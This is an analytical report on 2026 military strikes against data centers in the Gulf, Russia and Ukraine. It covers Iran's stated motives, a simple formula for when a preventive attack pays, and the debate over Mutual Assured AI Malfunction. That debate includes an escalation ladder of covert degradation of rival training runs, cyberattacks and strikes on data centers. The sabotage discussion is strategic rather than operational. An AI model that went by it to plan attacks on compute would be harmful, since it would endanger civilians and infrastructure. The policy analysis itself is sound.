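Much of the foreign press relied on translations of the IRGC's statements, which adds some uncertainty. In April, Xinhua reported that the IRGC had condemned "espionage" firms, while Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reported that it had warned "American intelligence companies specializing in information technology". "Espionage" implies that the companies were spying on Iran themselves, while "intelligence companies" could also mean that they sold software to those who were. Someone trying to learn what the IRGC thinks AI does would need the Persian original.

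By the fall, Rezaei was talking about the American economy. The Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Дата-центры под прицелом* (2026) summarizes an October interview in which he said that the pulse of the American economy in the region beat in Iran's part of the world. In November, he told CNN that attacks on data centers under construction would bring a "massive collapse" of the US capital market, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran’s top security official threatens ‘economic crisis’ if US restarts war*. The CNN statement supports the economic explanation, but with Wall Street rather than the Gulf as the main victim.

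The change may reflect the audience as much as Iran's beliefs. The IRGC published its spring threats through its own news outlet, a Telegram channel and Tasnim, which reach many Iranians. For them, revenge for assassinations is a strong reason to attack. Rezaei gave the fall interviews to CNN and to Press TV, which broadcasts to foreign viewers. Americans have more reason to worry about their savings.

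Both of Rezaei's threats also came while negotiations were going badly. The October threat accompanied a complaint that the latest US response to Iran's peace proposal was "insufficient", according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). By late November, Iran was under a US naval blockade and facing a currency crisis. In *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Stephen reads the November threat as an attempt to exploit worries about the huge sums invested in AI. Stephen notes that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do such damage, and that the United States should have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. Rezaei may not believe the threat himself, but it could still be useful as a threat to investors.

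Some of the statements are hard to reconcile. The title of the October interview, PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), is a plain threat, but Rezaei said in the interview that Iran had not yet put these sites on its list of targets, a remark the Egyptian outlet Veto also reported. Yet Tasnim had published a list of 29 sites seven months earlier, and Iran had already hit some of Amazon's buildings. Rezaei may have meant the new AI campuses, or a list belonging to the Supreme National Security Council rather than the IRGC. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat any one list as Iran's settled policy.

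None of these statements is a military doctrine on AI, which would set out what commanders should attack first, what they should hold back and who can approve a strike. The Small Wars Journal article has "IRGC Targeting Doctrine" in its subtitle, but its evidence is a pattern of threats and attacks. Inferring a doctrine from that pattern and then using it to explain the same attacks would be circular.

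### Who chose the targets, and what they missed

It is unclear who decided to attack Amazon on March 1. The first day of bombing had killed Khamenei and senior commanders, and RUSI says a more junior commander may have made the choice. RUSI reasonably considers this largely irrelevant to the strikes' strategic effects, but it matters a great deal for inferring what Iran thinks about AI. A local commander might choose a data center because it was large and easy to find, without knowing or caring whether it ran AI.

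We can learn more about the IRGC's leaders from the July attack. The IRGC attributed it to its Aerospace Force, combined it with attacks on radars and published a justification the same day. Those steps make the attack look more like a decision by senior officers, though they might have written the justification after choosing the target.

The public record also consists mostly of attacks that succeeded. Suppose Iran launches 100 drones at undefended data centers and 1,000 at well-defended air bases. If 20 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second get through, each type of target receives 20 hits. An observer who counted only the hits would conclude that Iran cared equally about both, even though it launched ten times as many drones at the air bases.

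The same bias could hide an interest in AI. Air defenses stopped most of Iran's drones, and nobody outside the armed forces involved can be sure where each one was going. If Iran had sent drones toward Stargate UAE, observers might have assumed they were heading for the nearby air base.

Claims of attacks can partly fill this gap. On April 2 the IRGC said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the city's government said this was false. The claim shows that the IRGC wanted people to think it was attacking more than one technology company, whether or not Iran fired anything at Oracle.

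### What other attackers' choices suggest

The strike on Bank Sepah in Tehran is not evidence that the United States or Israel considers data centers important because of AI. If the attacker chose the bank because it paid Iran's armed forces, the attacker valued the payroll records and might have attacked a warehouse of paper payroll files for the same reason. The strike also does not show that either country is indifferent to Iranian AI, since Iran may have few AI sites worth bombing.

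Ukraine's choice of targets is better evidence of an interest in AI than Iran's. Two of the three Yandex data centers Ukraine hit reportedly housed supercomputers for training AI, and it later struck Sberbank's unfinished site. Iran damaged a few cloud buildings over several months, while in one month Ukraine hit sites with about a tenth of Russia's data center capacity.

But Ukraine had other reasons to choose Yandex. It is Russia's largest technology company, so an attacker that wanted to cause widespread disruption would probably choose the same buildings. Zelensky's claim to be responding in kind is also more convincing than Iran's, because Russia had just spent two weeks attacking data centers in Kyiv. No training supercomputer has been publicly reported at the Kaluga site. The attacks would be stronger evidence of an interest in AI if Ukraine had skipped larger data centers to attack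 the ones with supercomputers.

Soliman wrote in May that Moscow and Kyiv had both treated data centers as strategic targets "from day one" of their war. That is roughly right for Russia, given its cruise missile attack in 2022, but overstated for Ukraine, whose first known physical strike on a Russian data center came more than four years into the war. Ukraine had long-range drones well before then, so it would probably have attacked sooner if it had always thought Russian computing was a vital target. The delay suggests that Russia's attacks on Kyiv, or a growing belief in the importance of Russian AI, changed Ukraine's priorities.

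### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful new evidence would be a record of where Iran aimed. Radar tracks, wreckage or captured flight plans could show whether drones that never arrived were heading for data centers, and whether any were heading for Stargate UAE. If many were heading for data centers, the small number of hits would reflect good air defenses rather than a lack of interest.

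Internal Iranian documents would be better evidence of motive than speeches. A target file from before March 1 that described the military software at a particular site would support the military explanation. One that contained only an address, the building's size and Amazon's name would favor opportunity or retaliation. An estimate of how investors would react would favor the economic explanation.

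If the fighting resumes, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus may be running by then, which would also make Iran's choices easier to interpret. If Iran attacked Amazon's ordinary cloud sites again and left a working AI campus alone, that would be hard to reconcile with a high opinion of AI, unless the campus was much better defended. An attack on a Chinese data center, or on an ordinary Khazna building with no American tenant, would support the opportunity explanation.

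A strike on the campus would need closer study. If it came just after the United States had bombed Iranian power plants, Iran would be carrying out its threat from April, and retaliation would explain the timing. If Iran struck without such a provocation, just before OpenAI or another large tenant was due to sign a lease, the economic explanation would be more plausible. The military explanation would be most plausible if Iran had learned that US forces were using the campus, attacked the halls they used, and attacked those halls again after repairs.

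## How the value of compute changes deterrence and preventive attack

Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked data centers in 2026, so each strike added fairly little to the retaliation they faced. A state that attacks a rival's data center in peacetime risks starting the war. It might still attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later, which strategists call a preventive attack. As compute becomes more valuable, governments have more reason both to consider such an attack and to retaliate against one.

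### When a preventive attack pays

A preventive attack makes sense to a government only if the chance of success times the advantage it removes exceeds the expected cost of retaliation. In symbols:

p × A > C

Here p is the chance that the attack works, A is the value to the attacker of removing the rival's advantage, and C is the attacker's expected loss from retaliation, in the same units as A.

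For a data center, A depends on how much computing the rival loses. If s is the share of the rival's compute at the site and t is the number of years the rival needs to replace that compute, the loss is s × t, as a fraction of one year's compute. If a site with 5 percent of a rival's compute stays offline for six months, the rival loses 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent of one year's compute.

Let V be the value to the attacker of the rival losing a full year's compute. If the value of smaller losses is proportional, A equals s × t × V. With an 80 percent chance of success, an attack on the 5 percent site is worthwhile only if V is more than 50 times C. The table shows how quickly this threshold falls for a larger site or a slower repair.

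| Share of rival's compute | Time offline | Loss, in one year's compute | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 months | 2.5% | 50 × C |
| 5% | 12 months | 5% | 25 × C |
| 40% | 6 months | 20% | 6.3 × C |
| 40% | 18 months | 60% | 2.1 × C |

*Illustrative figures, with an 80 percent chance of success.*

Fast construction makes attacks on data centers less attractive. If a rival's compute doubles every year and an attack disables a site with 5 percent of it, new sites would restore the old total in just under four weeks, even if the rival never repaired the damaged one. A chip shortage makes attacks more attractive, because lost compute takes longer to replace.

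The same arithmetic helps explain why the attacks of 2026 happened during wars. Ukraine hit sites that held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. If those sites stayed offline for six months, Russia would lose about 5.5 percent of a year's capacity, which is probably too little to justify starting a war with a nuclear power. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so its C included only whatever extra retaliation the strikes provoked.

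*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a paper from the American research organization RAND, examines when states might attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the paper's framework: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness and costs of preventive action, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable.

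Three of these correspond roughly to A, p and C. Belief that war is inevitable lowers C. Suppose an attack would certainly start a war that causes 100 units of harm, and leaders see a 60 percent chance of an equally harmful war later if they do nothing. They already expect 60 units of harm, so attacking now adds only 40.

The RAND paper concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. This may be because a state with AGI could use it to help the attack succeed and to limit retaliation.

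The risk of attack depends as much on what leaders believe about AI as on what it can do. According to the paper, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to build AGI to keep its lead. Clark points out that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could therefore make them more willing to attack.

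Leaders might also overestimate A. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence, and would sometimes fail.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The table treats every percentage point of compute as equally valuable. That would be wrong if one project were close to producing an AI that could give its owner lasting dominance, because a six-month delay might then decide who got there first. An attacker could accept a very high C to stop such a project, even if it used only a small share of the rival's compute.

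Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a theory of deterrence around this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built and controlled one could dominate everyone else, and losing control of it would put everyone in danger. They argue that other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and that a state that expected this would not try to race ahead.

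They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program and add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

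The proposal arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the project and covertly degrading its training runs. It could then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival another chance to stop, and a milder step may be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues also favor building data centers in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss their red lines, let each other inspect AI sites, and avoid protecting them in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

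In an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, since both end up without it. The objection is serious when the prize is large. A $100 billion project with a 90 percent chance of being ended by sabotage is still worth funding if success is worth more than $1 trillion. A government that expected success to bring world domination would value it at far more than that.

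Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if the project continues. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose a slower and less alarming way to develop AI. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage can slow a rival, but it gives less support to the claim that no state would dare to race.

### Red lines that are hard to see

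A missile launch in a nuclear standoff is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI advances in many small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any single step would seem to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

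*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A model's ability to do AI research improves along with its general programming skill, and developers can add to that ability after training ends. Even the developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and a foreign government has to rely on spies to judge it.

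Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, yet a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state with poor information might miss a rival's real advance or sabotage the rival over normal activity. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival runs 50 large projects and one is dangerous. If intelligence agencies have a 90 percent chance of flagging the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of flagging each harmless one, they will flag about six projects on average, and each flagged project will have only about a 16 percent chance of being the dangerous one.

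Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the comparison does little to solve the problem of detection, because everyone would notice a grid failure, while a data center running a recursion might look much like one answering customers' questions.

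### Too many sites, and knowledge that survives

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even a much smaller target list would be difficult. A rival might divide its compute equally among 20 sites, and an attacker might try to disable ten of them for six months. If each attack has an independent 80 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11 percent. On average, eight would succeed, and the rival would lose 20 percent of a year's compute. To cause that delay, the attacker would have to carry out a large air campaign on another power's territory.

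MIRI uses Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, to make a similar point about cyberattacks. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is even more varied, and operators who notice an attack can turn off the power. In the war games MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but never stopped either, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small.

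Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate how fragile AI development is. The largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. Most labs have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The point about supply is especially persuasive because a chip shortage increases t at every site at once.

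The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. A single training run may depend on one large cluster, so an attacker could interrupt the run far more easily than cripple a national AI industry. But developers who still have their methods and a copy of the partly trained model can resume the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to rebuild or move its project.

Stealing a rival's model might also be a less drastic option than destroying its data centers. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, which would narrow the gap without damaging anything. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. A state that can copy a rival's model has less reason to bomb the computers that made it, although the rival would still have more chips to run copies on.

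### Escalation

Sabotage could provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile strike on an American data center to be even more dangerous. China might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American leaders expected that choice, they would have little reason to fear China's threat of sabotage.

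*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Because those less escalatory options would no longer work, a worried government would have to choose quickly between a missile strike and doing nothing.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing powerful models but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage each other's work. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such deterrence. Both work for MIRI, but they don't single out MAIM, since they rate the risk just as high if the US government races to build advanced AI itself.

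Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the AI race, not from their proposal. Without agreed deterrence, they expect frightened states to attack sooner and with less warning. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as self-defense against a state's pursuit of total dominance, which they consider the aggressive act.

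The reply assumes that leaders will agree on who is bidding for dominance. An American company that trains a larger model to sell more subscriptions could look to Beijing like part of such a bid. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI programs. Since neither would fully trust the promise, both would also make their AI infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

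Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no state gains complete superiority at a single moment. If AI research suddenly sped up, a promise made in calmer times might not hold.

### What the attacks of 2026 can say about the theory

None of the attacks in 2026 directly tested MAIM, because Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, whatever its exact motives. It hit ordinary cloud sites and did not attack Stargate UAE, the one project in the region that resembles those MAIM is about.

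The attacks weakened one objection to MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney described missile attacks on data centers as beyond the pale, and thought the norm against them would have to change before MAIM could work. Iran, Russia and Ukraine have now attacked data centers and given public reasons for doing so. But these attacks took place in wartime, and the norm may still hold between two nuclear powers at peace.

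The outage at Amazon's Bahrain region also provides some evidence about t. The region has been offline for more than seven months, but Iran kept attacking while Amazon was trying to make repairs, so a single strike in peacetime might do less lasting damage.

Ukraine's attack on Sberbank's unfinished data center comes closest to a preventive attack, because the site could not yet have helped Russia. But Ukraine was already at war, and there is no public evidence that it was trying to stop a particular AI model.

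The comparison with Iran's nuclear program looks less reassuring after July, when Iran fired cruise missiles at Amazon in Bahrain the day after US forces struck the Darkhovin nuclear site. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project should likewise expect retaliation against a target unrelated to AI, such as a port or a power grid. That makes C hard to estimate in advance and the lower steps of an escalation ladder less safe than they look.

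In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) treat Iran's strikes and its threat against Stargate UAE as signs of a wider contest. In their model, states build up their own AI power and degrade a rival's by targeting its electricity, water, datasets and skilled workers as well as its chips. An attacker could also encourage local opposition to new data centers and power plants, which would slow construction with little risk of war. The model has no numbers yet, so it cannot show which of these methods would work best. It also assumes that a nation's AI power depends on its total compute, which makes data centers look important from the outset.

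### Host, patron and attacker

A state that hosts AI for a powerful patron attracts the interest of both the patron and its enemies. Iran threatened the UAE's largest AI campus, for example, and a few months later, in July, the United States gave the UAE the same access to chips as longstanding NATO allies.

Whether hosting makes a country safer depends on whether the expected retaliation for an attack grows faster than the enemy's gain from it. If the UAE's share of American compute rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, an enemy would have about ten times as much to gain from destroying it. To deter the enemy equally well, the expected damage from retaliation would also have to be about ten times as large. Washington might well care more about a larger site, but there is no reason to assume that its resolve would grow in proportion.

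The host also faces risks that the patron does not. According to Marks, Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform, which uses Microsoft's cloud and G42's technology, provides 950 government services to 2.5 million residents. If an enemy attacked data centers there to hurt the United States, people in Abu Dhabi could lose access to health care and license renewals.

The patron's main choice is whether to defend private sites abroad. A public promise to treat an attack on an American data center like one on a military base would raise C for the enemy. It would also commit the United States to fight over a company's property, and companies might then build more in dangerous places because the government would bear some of the risk. Without a promise, an enemy could reasonably see attacking a data center as a less risky way to hurt the United States than attacking a base.

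Companies cannot protect data centers from military attack alone. UNIDIR notes that large cloud companies have strong cybersecurity and plans for natural disasters, but did not design their data centers for military threats. It wants governments and companies to agree in advance on who is responsible for protecting the data centers.

The patron also depends on its host. Clancy and Naugle compare a country that relies on foreign AI infrastructure to an air force that uses another nation's airfields and can lose access to them during a crisis. An American company with chips in Abu Dhabi is in a similar position because the UAE controls the land and the electricity, though the UAE could not easily run the site without American chips and software.

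The compute an attacker wants to destroy may be in a neutral country. Besides raising legal problems, a strike there could bring the host and its allies into the war, so C rises sharply. If the attacker spares the neutral sites, its enemy can move work to them, and A falls. Either way, the attack becomes less attractive, which gives a state at war a reason to spread its computing across countries that its enemy does not want to fight.

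The attacker can also try to avoid open war. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect Russia to look for ways to threaten data centers in northern Europe, particularly through "gray-zone" attacks, hostile acts that would not normally start a war. A cut cable or an unexplained fire might disable a site while leaving NATO governments unsure how to respond.

### Taiwan and Johor

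Taiwan shows why an attacker might prefer to capture a data center. Companies are building AI data centers and undersea cable connections in southern Taiwan. Most analysts expect a Chinese invasion to focus on the major ports or key terrain around Taipei, in the north. Vogt and Kollars think the southern sites could give China another source of leverage, and that seizing them, perhaps intact, could become a key military task.

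Capturing a data center in working order increases the attacker's lead in compute by twice as much as destroying it, because the attacker gains the compute its rival loses. If two rivals each have 100 units of compute and one destroys a site holding 5 of the other's units, it gains a lead of 5. If it captures the site instead, it has 105 units and its rival has 95, a lead of 10.

The second result would be hard to achieve. The attacker would need electricity, cooling, network connections, spare parts and people who could run the machines. The owners could erase the data and wreck the chips before leaving. Defenders might plan to destroy the site, much as retreating armies have blown up bridges. An attacker that expected this would have less reason to send troops there.

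Taiwan's chip factories matter far more to the global balance than its data centers, because they make most of the world's most advanced chips. A war that stopped production would make damaged data centers everywhere harder to replace. If the replacement time t rose from six months to two years, destroying a site with 5 percent of a rival's compute would deprive the rival of the equivalent of 10 percent of one year's compute instead of 2.5 percent. Attacks on data centers in other countries would become more tempting just as a major war was beginning.

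Singapore is a hub for undersea cables but has little room for new data centers, so American, Chinese and other companies have invested heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state next to it. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia directly. They think that in a wider war Beijing might instead use diplomatic pressure or other coercion to get American companies shut out of their data centers in Johor. It could also try to restrict data traffic from Johor to Singapore, which gives logistical support to the US military.

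Pressuring Malaysia, the host country, would suit China better than a missile attack. Malaysia could cut off American companies while leaving Chinese ones alone, whereas bombing would put both at risk. China could also offer to lift the pressure later, with the computers intact. The pressure might well fail, since Malaysia would lose investment and anger the US government by complying. But the consequences for China would be so much milder than those of an attack that even a modest chance of success could make it worthwhile.

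A company that built in Johor to avoid the dangers of Taiwan or the Gulf could lose its site because of a decision by the Malaysian government. American air defenses would not prevent that.

### Where to build

A country can best protect its data centers from foreign attack by keeping them on its own territory. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centers to remain in their own countries, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks could reach them. An attacker would have to risk a war between major powers to destroy one.

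Concentrating compute in a few large sites could waste some of that advantage. Planned American sites include an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas and a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana. If completed, the Texas campus alone would be more than half the size of the world's total AI compute at the start of 2026, which was about 20 gigawatts. Its share of American compute would be smaller by the time it was finished, but it would still be an unusually valuable target for a saboteur or an enemy with long-range missiles.

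Allied territory is the next safest choice if the alliance would respond to an attack. Norway has plentiful hydropower and belongs to NATO, and Google is building an 840-megawatt campus there. An open missile attack on the campus would be extremely risky for Russia, though gray-zone sabotage would be less risky.

Territory that offers cheap power, quick construction and nearby users can also be within easy reach of an enemy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Chris Chivvis warned in The Washington Post before the war that drones made Saudi Arabia and the UAE dangerous places for critical AI data centers. Winter-Levy also warned repeatedly that concentrating American compute in the Gulf would create strategic vulnerabilities that policymakers had not dealt with.

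Mona Yacoubian and Samuel Zabin of CSIS identified data centers, the energy systems that power them and undersea cables as likely targets. Marks reports that their analysis appeared in the week the war began, so it may not have preceded the first Iranian missiles. Winter-Levy and Chivvis have the better claim to having predicted the attacks.

These warnings were about critical AI sites and do not rule out all data centers in the Gulf. An exposed site can reasonably handle work that can move elsewhere in an emergency, such as answering users' requests. A country would take a much greater risk by putting its largest training cluster there.

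The MAIM proposal and RAND's paper on preventive attack give conflicting advice on how a state should build its own data centers. The RAND paper recommends spreading computing over many well-protected sites with spare capacity, so that losing a few would not stop work on AGI. In the formula, this lowers both p and A. Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, worry that heavily protected projects would alarm rivals, and they want AI development to remain vulnerable to sabotage.

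Spreading ordinary computing for banks, hospitals and chatbots over many sites protects civilians and gives a rival little reason to suspect a bid for dominance. A large secret training cluster inside a mountain would look much more threatening. Governments could therefore disperse most of their computing while allowing inspections of the few sites able to train the most powerful models. MIRI would go further and put the red line at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities. That would also slow progress on useful AI.

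Policy in late 2026 has been inconsistent. The UAE is considering replacing its single giant campus with sites across the country, as the RAND paper would advise. Meanwhile, looser US export rules allow more advanced chips to go to the UAE, which is within range of Iranian attack.

In an August report, the think tank CNAS urged the US government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, includes military strikes on Chinese data centers among the extreme actions that Washington might have to consider. The recommendation is not US policy, and CNAS doubts that AGI is yet China's main goal in AI, though it is becoming a higher priority in Beijing.

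President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments could use it to discuss which AI projects each side would find intolerable, as Hendrycks and Khoja want, or to negotiate Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack.
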